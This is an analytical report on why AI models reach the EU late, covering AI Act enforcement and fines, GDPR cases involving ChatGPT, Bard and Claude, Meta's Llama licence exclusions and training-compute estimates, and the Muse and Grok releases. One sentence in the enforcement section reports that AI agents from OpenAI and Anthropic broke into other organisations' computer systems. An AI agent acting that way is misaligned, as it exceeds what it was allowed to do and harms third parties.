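The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can seek access to the model itself. Under the implementing regulation, this access can include the source code, the model's parameters and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see how officials are testing the model.

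*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request safeguards from a developer if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that does not comply with either kind of request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer changes to end an investigation.

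The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for every breach it lists. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model, but *Article 101* has no such tier.

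The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The amount must be proportionate, and the Commission has to take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, starting from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing.

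The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the "AI Omnibus", a 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act, did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For about another eight months, an older model can stay on sale in Europe without meeting duties that already apply to its successor. A developer that is unsure about a new model can keep serving European customers with the old one while it decides.

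### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues with the AI Office "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases in which the dialogues are not sufficient. These dialogues had been going on for a year by then, so a developer that took part should have had some idea of what the AI Office expected.

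The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145 people, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone, assuming that only about five to 15 developers would have models with systemic risk. With 38 safety staff, the AI Office has about three for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list.

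A shortage of staff at the AI Office mostly slows its answers to developers who are unsure what to do. It also limits how many developers the office can investigate properly at once. It does not create a queue of models waiting for approval, because the Act does not require approval. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

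The first formal action was a set of requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), says they went to more than 30 developers. That is well over twice as many as Epoch AI lists, so many recipients probably had no model above the threshold. The post adds that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or had not published a training summary.

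The Commission took a harder line in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as telling reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

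On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. A request for information does not stop a developer from selling a model. The closest precedent, the Digital Services Act, also suggests a slow start. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

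### Where a delay could still come from

Evaluation is the part of the process most likely to take weeks, but large developers already do much of it for their own reasons. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the Code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. These passages don't prove compliance, since a company can promise a test and then do it badly or skip it, and the final Code differs from the draft. But they suggest that the Code mostly calls for familiar kinds of work.

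The results of an evaluation are useful wherever the developer sells the model. If a developer needs four weeks to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, it has good reason to find out before releasing the model anywhere. The testing then delays the release for everyone. Europeans wait longer than others only if the developer releases the model elsewhere before finishing the work required in the EU. A company that normally tests little before a launch is therefore more likely to be late in Europe than one that tests thoroughly.

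The length of a delay is also evidence of its cause. Unfinished testing or paperwork could plausibly account for a few days or weeks. Finding and briefing outside evaluators for the first time might add another month or two. A year's delay is hard to explain this way unless the tests revealed a serious problem, in which case the developer would probably hold the model back in America too.

Uncertainty about what the Code requires could cause delays beyond those set by formal deadlines. The Code requires methods that are "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and safeguards that are "appropriate". A developer can do everything in its own framework and still find that the AI Office disagrees with it. Some companies may prefer to talk to the AI Office informally before a release, which the law does not require but which would look to outsiders much like waiting for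 approval.

The Act can also make a short delay attractive because its maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, a tenth of it from the EU, the maximum is €300 million, equal to 30% of its yearly EU revenue. Holding back a model for two weeks would cost the company at most about €38 million in EU revenue, and probably far less, because most customers would keep paying for older models. If its lawyers say they need two more weeks, the company has good reason to wait. It has less reason to wait once they have finished, and each extra week costs more if a rival's model is already on sale in the EU.

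A developer that publishes a model's weights has to be more certain that it complies before release, because it cannot take the weights back. If the Commission objects to a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off in the EU and restore it after fixing the problem. An open-weights developer that is unsure whether it complies may think it safer to leave the EU out of the licence.

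## Bard and Claude: chatbots that reached the EU late in 2023 and 2024

Europeans first had to wait for a major chatbot in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. National data protection authorities intervened under the GDPR.

### The Italian order against ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Europeans could use it from the start. The company had no EU subsidiary at the time, so under the GDPR every national authority could take separate action against it. A company with its main base in one EU country deals mostly with that country's authority, under the GDPR's "one-stop shop".

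ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, as a judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) recounts. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recalls other concerns, including that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that it had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13. A chatbot has to process what people type to answer them, and OpenAI responded to the ban by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

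Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a notice of 12 April 2023, set out the conditions for lifting the ban. By 30 April OpenAI had to publish a clear explanation of how it used personal data and ask new Italian users to declare that they were adults. It had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false statements about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. It also had to justify training on users' data by consent or "legitimate interest" instead of by its contract with them. OpenAI had until the end of September to introduce an age-verification system.

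ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April after an absence of about four weeks. By then, OpenAI had promised a form that would let people across the EU refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma overturned the fine in March 2026. It ruled that the Garante should have handed over the case in February 2024, when the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. PPC Land points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Three years after the order, Italy's case had therefore produced no ruling on whether the training was lawful.

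### Bard and the Irish regulator

Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. By June, people in 180 countries could use it, including the United States and the United Kingdom but no EU country (Brinkmann, 2023, *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*). Google has its European headquarters in Dublin, so its lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

In the second week of June, Google told the DPC that it would launch Bard in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said publicly that the DPC had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, according to Silicon Republic. Such an assessment identifies the risks that a company's use of personal data creates for people and how the company will reduce them. Google called off the launch.

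The DPC could delay Bard's launch without banning it. The GDPR has no general system of permits, and it requires a company to consult its regulator in advance only if the company's own assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. But Google would have been launching despite the stated doubts of the regulator that could fine it, about ten weeks after Italy had shown how quickly a regulator could stop a chatbot.

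Bard opened in the EU on 13 July 2023. The DPC said Google had made changes beforehand, "in particular increased transparency and changes to controls for users", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). Users could now find out how Google used their data and opt out of some of those uses.

Google itself attributed this delay to uncertainty about GDPR compliance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s AI Chatbot Bard Gets Belated European Release* (2023). Brazil got Bard on the same day, and Fortune (2023) noted that Brazil's data protection law is modelled on the GDPR. The same update added support for more than 40 languages, including German and Spanish, so language may explain some of the wait between March and June, but it can't explain why Google dropped a launch it had planned for that week.

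On 15 June, two days after news of the DPC's objection broke, the British regulator also wrote to Google, asking for any impact assessments of Bard and of PaLM 2, the language model behind it (ICO, 2023). British law on impact assessments was almost the same as Irish law, but British users had already had Bard for almost three months. Bard reached Ireland months later than Britain because the Irish regulator asked for the assessment before the launch, while the British regulator asked afterwards.

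Irish interest in PaLM 2 continued after Bard's launch. GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google’s AI models* reported that the DPC had opened an inquiry into whether Google protected people's privacy when it developed the model. By then Google had largely replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini.

### Claude 3 Opus and its 71 days

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. European programmers could use it through the API that day, but the web app, Claude.ai, opened in the EU only on 14 May, 71 days later. This was the only period GovAI found in which a delay kept Europeans from the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The UK had no such period.

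The 71 days apply only to the web app. Europeans waited less than two weeks for the iPhone app, which Anthropic launched in the United States earlier in May, as Silicon Republic reported, and brought to Europe on 14 May. Data Phoenix noted that individuals had to pay €18 a month plus VAT to use Opus at launch, while the free version ran on a lesser model. Euronews (2024) reported that Claude arrived hours after OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT.

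Anthropic's reason for holding back the app is less certain than Google's for holding back Bard. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* cites media reports attributing the delay to Europe's stricter data protection rules. Techzine's *Anthropic chatbot Claude now available in Europe* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the company's commitment to "accuracy, security, and privacy", which hints at data protection but doesn't explain the wait. The app could handle French, German, Italian and Spanish when it arrived, so Anthropic may also have wanted time to prepare for those markets, though that wouldn't explain the delay in English-speaking Ireland.

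The 10^25 threshold is a poor explanation for the delay, because the duties it triggers were still more than a year away and would have covered the API too.

### Why the app is harder to launch than the API

Under the GDPR, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and so has most of the duties. A "processor" handles data only on a controller's instructions.

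Suppose a Dutch insurer uses Claude through the API to summarise claims. The insurer decides to send its customers' medical details to the model, so it needs a legal ground and must inform those customers and respond if they ask for their data to be deleted. Anthropic normally acts as the insurer's processor, under a contract that limits what Anthropic may do with the text.

If one of those customers enters the same medical details into Claude.ai, along with a complaint about her doctor, Anthropic is now the controller and must have its own legal ground, privacy notice and procedure for handling requests. It must also consider children, who are much more likely to sign up for a free chatbot than for an API account. Several of the Garante's conditions for ChatGPT concerned these issues.

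Training is different, because the developer is the controller for the personal data it trains on, whichever channel it later sells through. Claude 3 Opus was trained on the same data whether people used it through the app or the API. If Anthropic had mainly worried about whether it could lawfully use that data, it would have had reason to hold back both. That it released the API suggests it was more worried about dealing with consumers directly.

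### What the GDPR requires of training and chatbots

The authorities had not agreed on how the GDPR applied to language models. In September 2024 the Irish regulator put the main questions to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The EDPB answered on 17 December, about 21 months after the Italian order, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which covers collecting training data from websites, followed in July 2026.

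The most basic question is whether a developer has any legal ground for training on personal data. Consent rarely works for text from the open web, since a developer cannot find and ask everyone mentioned on millions of pages. That leaves legitimate interest, and the EDPB accepted in 2024 that a developer can rely on it after passing a three-part test:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
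- The personal data must be necessary. If the developer could achieve the same purpose without them, or with less intrusion, it fails.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third part is the hardest to predict. It depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect less privacy than someone who restricts a post to friends. A developer can strengthen its case by, for example, replacing names with fake ones or letting anyone opt out before training, with no reason required. The opinion therefore gave developers a usable argument, but each authority still decides case by case whether a developer has argued it well enough.

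Sensitive data are a bigger obstacle, and the 2024 opinion expressly left them out of its analysis. The GDPR prohibits using data about matters such as health, religion or political opinions, with limited exceptions. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in one batch and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item can bring the whole batch under the prohibition. Any large copy of the web will contain sensitive items. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, the prohibition might not block a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, provided it takes measures to avoid collecting them and to stop the model from spreading them. Whether those measures are enough again depends on the case.

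Transparency rules normally require a developer to tell people that it is using their data, but it may publish a general notice instead if contacting them individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one of the draft's examples, a developer that scrapes 20 years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers can use a public notice. In another, a developer that trains on recent discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, has to write to them.

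Accuracy has been a harder problem, because language models can make up facts about real people. In May 2024 a taskforce of European authorities concluded that OpenAI's measures helped users avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The 2026 draft recommends reliable sources, dated records and spot checks before training. These would improve the training data, but a model can still produce false statements even if everything it was trained on is true. If the authorities applied the principle strictly, probably no current chatbot could fully comply.

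People also have rights over their data, including a right to object when a developer relies on legitimate interest. Objecting is most effective before training begins, because a trained model has no file on each person that the developer can erase, and the EDPB acknowledges that removing personal data from a trained model is not easy. The 2024 opinion suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and using them so that people have time to object, which could in principle delay a model everywhere, not just in Europe.

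The EDPB said little in its opinion about the impact assessment, the document the DPC was missing in June 2023. It called such assessments an important part of showing compliance and referred to general guidance from 2017, but did not analyse what one for an AI model should contain. Even so, the assessment is among the easiest of these requirements for a developer to meet before a launch, since it mainly involves doing the analysis and writing it down.

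Businesses that buy access to a model also have some responsibility for checking how it was trained. The opinion says a model can retain personal data in its parameters, and counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data is insignificant. If a model is not anonymous, a business deploying it should check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. The law firm Alston & Bird warns that businesses can face enforcement action if they skip this check. For the Dutch insurer, the check would mean at least finding out where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had ruled against the developer.

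*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed to a proposed GDPR article stating that developers may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Many developers already do so, and the article would make this more legally secure. It is not law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The privacy group noyb opposes the change, calling it "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

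### Sora, deep research and Grok 3

More delays followed around the time of the EDPB's opinion. OpenAI released Sora, its video generator, on 9 December 2024, but not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. Users there got it on 28 February 2025, 81 days later. ChatGPT's deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles long reports, came out on 2 February 2025 and reached European subscribers on 5 February.

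MSPoweruser's *Why is xAI's new Grok 3 model not available in Europe?* groups Sora and deep research with Grok 3 as examples of Europe falling behind, but gives no reason from OpenAI for either delay. Data protection is a plausible reason for Sora's, since GovAI found that image, audio and video models seemed to face greater regulatory barriers than text models. The three-day delay for deep research could equally have been an ordinary gradual rollout.

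xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, but visitors to Grok's website from the EU and the UK saw a "coming soon" message, which said xAI was "prioritizing compliance with local data protection and privacy laws". Companies have an interest in blaming regulation when a product isn't ready, but this explanation fits the countries involved. The 10^25 threshold is a less likely explanation, because the duties it triggers had not yet begun and would never have applied in Britain.

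## Meta's Llama and Muse models: exclusion of the EU by licence and by product

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. Llama was then Meta's main family of open-weight models. Axios, which published the statement, reported that Meta would also withhold later multimodal models but would offer Europeans a larger, text-only Llama model it was about to release.

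Meta's dispute was over the GDPR, not the AI Act, which was two weeks from becoming law. The company wanted to train models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, but had had to stop a month earlier.

### The dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts

Meta announced the training plan in May 2024 and meant to start in June. The plan covered publicly visible posts, photos and captions, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*. Meta did not ask users for consent but told them how to opt out. It says it sent more than two billion notifications in the EU, over four per resident.

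Privacy groups objected, and one of them, noyb, filed complaints with 11 national authorities because it wanted Meta to ask people first. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that 11 authorities themselves objected, which may misread those complaints. Ireland's Data Protection Commission then asked Meta to postpone the training, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*, and Meta paused it. Axios calls the request an order. A company can challenge an order in court, but a request leaves it without a ruling on what it has to change. About two weeks after the pause, regulators across the region sent Meta dozens of questions.

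Meta felt it had been treated unfairly. It had briefed regulators months before the announcement and said it had addressed the little feedback it received. It also said Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. It argued in a blog post, quoted in Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty* (2024), that without Europeans' public posts its models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics".

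The privacy groups reply that posting in public is different from agreeing to let the post be used to train an AI model. Someone who shared a family photo in 2012 could hardly have expected this use, and the other people in the photo may have no account and may not have been notified. Such expectations matter under the GDPR's test for legitimate interest. Google's and OpenAI's practices don't make Meta's plan lawful. Meta had a stronger case about the delay, since Europe's data protection authorities did not publish a common position on AI training until December 2024.

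Events in Britain and Brazil make it more believable that data protection was the real reason. Britain has almost the same data protection law as the EU, and Meta had paused training there too, but it still planned to release the multimodal model to British users. A Meta representative told Axios that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. In Brazil, which had no AI Act, Meta also withdrew its generative AI after the national regulator rejected the privacy terms under which it trained AI on users' data. By October 2024 both countries were getting the Meta AI chatbot, but TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU* noted that no country in continental Europe was included.

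### What the Llama licences allow

Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 and carried out its July announcement in two sentences near the end of its *Use Policy*. Section 1(a) of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives licensees a "worldwide" right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. But the agreement incorporates the *Use Policy*, which withholds these rights for multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. The restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain such a model. Meta used the same wording for Llama 4 in 2025.

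The restriction falls almost entirely on European developers, a milder result than people had expected in July. Axios had warned that the decision could stop foreign companies from selling products built on these models in Europe, and *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* stated that it would.

A start-up in Lyon may not build an app for reading photographed invoices on Llama 3.2's vision models, but a competitor in Texas may, and may sell the app in Lyon. The start-up could use the competitor's app as an end user. It could also set up an American subsidiary to build its own, because Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* allows a non-EU company to use the models even if it belongs to an EU group. But the parent company's engineers in Lyon could not help develop or distribute the product. If the Texan competitor opened an office in Lyon, its engineers there could work on the model for the company,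 but could not use it for their own projects.

The case is less clear if the start-up pays an American cloud company to run the model instead of downloading it. The cloud company's service contains the model, but the start-up is building its own product on that service, so it is hard to call the start-up an end user. Researchers and public bodies that are unsure can write to Meta, which decides case by case.

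The clause's boundary is also odd for a restriction based on data protection, because it excludes only the EU, while the GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Meta's lawyers knew the difference, because the same agreement makes Meta's Irish subsidiary the contracting party for licensees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. That subsidiary could therefore license the vision models to a company in Oslo but not to one in Stockholm. If Meta had only wanted to limit its exposure under the GDPR, it would have had reason to exclude Norway too.

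Besides excluding the EU in its licence, Meta restricted downloads there. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes a notice on the models' pages at Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, stating that Meta had disallowed access in the EU. This stops casual downloads, but copies are still available on other sites.

The clause also appears in the policy for Llama 3.3. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, a user, ptrdvn, asked whether it covered the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta replied that the clause did not apply because the model was text only. Both of the Llama 4 models Meta released could handle images, so Europeans had no text-only alternative. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) reported that EU companies and residents were excluded.

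### Llama as a test of the threshold explanation

Meta released Llama models both above and below the 10^25 threshold, and excluded the EU from only some of them. If the threshold were the reason for the exclusions, the excluded models should be the ones above it.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta released the text-only model in July 2024, days after announcing that it would keep multimodal models out of the EU. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* confirms that the Llama 3.1 family was available to EU users. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for European companies, and Meta's FAQ mentions an EU restriction only for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4.

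The larger Llama 3.2 vision model has 90 billion parameters, but Meta built it on a text model with 70 billion, which it had trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24

Meta then trained the model to handle images. That training would have needed another 3.7 × 10^24 operations, more than half as much as the text training, to bring the total to the threshold. This is unlikely, because the model already had most of its abilities by then. The training compute of the smaller vision model, built on a text model with eight billion parameters, is far below the threshold.

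The Llama 4 models are also below the threshold. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17 billion parameters for each token, so the same formula gives 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick.

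| Model | Released | Handles images | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Licensed to EU firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | September 2024 | Yes | 6.3 × 10^24, plus image training | No |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | Yes | 4.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Yes | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

Meta licensed EU firms to use the one model that was clearly above the threshold, and withheld three that were probably or certainly below it. The reverse would be expected if the threshold explained Meta's decisions. All three withheld models handle images.

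The 10^25 threshold had been public since December 2023, although the duties for models above it did not begin until August 2025. By offering Llama 3.1 405B in the EU in 2024, Meta accepted that it would one day have to evaluate the model there or withdraw it. It could have avoided this with the licence clause it used two months later. Either Meta was not much worried about these duties, or it thought them too distant to matter. The comparison doesn't show which, or how Meta would treat a similar model now that the Commission can impose fines.

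The comparison also doesn't prove that the GDPR was the cause. Text from the web contains plenty of personal data, and Meta has never explained in detail why images posed a greater problem. One plausible reason is that photos show faces, homes and bystanders. Another is that Meta planned to use the multimodal models in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, which have cameras, as Axios reported. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributed the exclusion to concerns over GDPR compliance.

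Even so, the licence clause does little to solve a GDPR problem. If Meta had trained a model unlawfully on Europeans' data, refusing to license it to a European firm would not undo the training, and Europeans could still use the model through foreign products. The clause would mainly let Meta avoid supplying the model to European businesses that might be held responsible for how Meta trained it. It also put pressure on European regulators, whether or not Meta intended that, because European firms would blame them for losing access to the model.

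### Meta AI and the return to European data

Meta launched its Meta AI chatbot in the United States in autumn 2023 and in Europe in March 2025, about a year and a half later. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta complained of having to navigate a "complex regulatory system" and said it wanted to reach "parity with the US" over time.

According to The Decoder, the European version could chat in six languages but could not create or edit images or answer questions about them, and these features were also unavailable to European owners of Ray-Ban smart glasses. Meta also confirmed that it had not trained the underlying model on data from EU users. The release therefore left out both images and European posts, which Meta had argued over with regulators.

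This weakens one of Meta's arguments. In June 2024 the company said that without local information it could offer only "a second-rate experience", as ITPro reported. Nine months later it launched the chatbot in Europe without EU users' data. The launch showed that European posts were not a technical requirement, though the chatbot may have known less than it should have about Polish slang or French television. The product's most obvious gaps, the missing image features, were unrelated to regional knowledge.

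In April 2025 Meta revived the plan that had stalled in June 2024. It announced that it would train on public posts by adults in the EU and on their conversations with Meta AI, again with a way to opt out. A German consumer organisation tried to stop it, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later, after almost a year's delay.

### The Muse models in the EU

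Meta's next family of models is a second test of the threshold explanation, this time with the AI Act's duties in force. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reported that Meta launched the model on 8 April 2026. Meta's training summary, published under the Act, gives the same date for the model's release on the EU market. Muse Spark works with images as well as text, so Meta would have withheld it from the EU under its July 2024 policy.

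The summary also shows how much the data dispute had eased. Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts and what users typed to the model among its sources, and says the data include the EU's official languages. Meta last updated its summary for Muse Image, a model that generates pictures, on 6 July 2026, and gives 7 July as the model's EU market date.

Meta did this without signing the Code of Practice. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. Meta would be a likely company to keep a model out of the EU for fear of the Act, yet on paper it released Muse Spark there on the first day.

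Meta's summaries of its training data give little detail. For the most important websites Meta collected data from, the Muse Spark summary only refers readers to a page about the company's web crawlers. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by AIAL in Dublin, gave the summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Several of Anthropic's summaries got the same grades. The AI Office may still demand more, but writing summaries like these is unlikely to have delayed a release.

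An EU market date is a poor guide to what ordinary Europeans could use. At launch, outside developers could get Muse Spark only if Meta had picked them for a private preview of its API, according to AI Directory. The clearest delay since then involves an AI agent built on the model, also called Muse, which can book trips or shop on a user's behalf. Meta launched the agent in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December, 90 days later.

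Most of that wait can't be due to EU law. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Britain got the agent only two weeks before the EU did. British users had waited about 11 weeks in a country without an AI Act or a DMA. The underlying model had also been on the EU market for eight months by then, at least nominally. The last two weeks might reflect an EU rule, or Meta may have wanted to try the agent in one European country before releasing it in 27.

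The date when Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, reached Europe is less clear. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta released it on 12 October 2026 through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code, and said it would also power the agent's paid tier. If the paid plans in the EU also use Muse Wonder, European subscribers had it by 7 December at the latest. European programmers may have had it through the API since October. AIAL's lists of published and missing training summaries do not include one for Muse Wonder.

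### Open weights and the limits of the exemption

As The Next Web explains, the AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from technical documentation only if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence also may not ban commercial use or limit the number of users.

Llama never met those conditions. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for permission, which it may refuse. Few companies are that large, but a user limit of any size disqualifies the licence. The licence also denied the vision models to developers based in the EU, so it was not free and open in the ordinary sense either.

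Under Recital 104 of the Act, even a perfectly free licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's duties. The exemption for open models lets developers explain less because anyone can examine the model. That reasoning doesn't hold for systemic risk, because people can inspect a model's weights for months without finding out whether it would help someone plan an attack. Publishing the weights may also increase that risk, since users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

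Meta's two open-weight Muse models probably fall on different sides of this line. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and a standard Apache 2.0 licence. A model of that size would need about 55 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, but the larger model's training doesn't count towards the total. Muse Glimmer therefore very likely qualifies for the exemption.

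Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026, is harder to classify against the threshold of 10^25 operations. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. A model that uses that many parameters per token crosses the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens. Meta's summary for the original Muse Spark reports more than ten trillion tokens in each of three categories (text, images and video, and audio). If Meta trained the open version on all of that data once, it used at least 7.6 × 10^24 operations, not counting any later training or synthetic data. The total is probably above 10^25.

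Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the exemption rewards Meta's policy of opening lesser models and keeping its best one closed. The argument holds for Muse Glimmer but is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because of both the model's likely compute and its licence. The licence is Meta's own, and its "limited commercial terms" allow "many developers" to use the model for free. If some developers have to pay or ask permission, the licence also fails the test for the exemption.

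European firms seem to have access to Muse Spark Open. Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands, is among the companies that sell access to it. A clause like Llama 4's would bar Nebius from running the model without a special agreement. Nebius may have such an agreement, since Meta has committed up to $27 billion to the company, but the simpler explanation is that Meta has dropped the exclusion.

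Meta has not released Muse Wonder's weights to anyone, so developers in the EU and the US alike cannot run the model on their own machines. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing safety and capabilities. Five weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them.

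## Grok 4.5: a six-day delay in July 2026

Grok 4.5 reached the EU days after its American launch, and both the trade press and a company that helped build the model blamed the AI Act. Unlike Bard, Claude 3 Opus and the Llama models, Grok 4.5 came out after the Act's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect, so the Act could have caused its delay.

### When Europeans got access

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5, Says Model Most Capable For Coding, Office Work*, the company said the model was not yet available in the EU in any of its products or through its API console, and that it expected to open access in mid-July. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the AI Act requires, is dated 8 July and gives 14 July as the date of placing on the EU market. The company apparently wrote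 that date six days in advance, so the summary doesn't prove that access opened as planned.

SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* for developers announced on 17 July that Grok 4.5 had become available to EU users in the API console. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, recorded on 21 July that SpaceXAI had removed its "not available yet" note for the EU.

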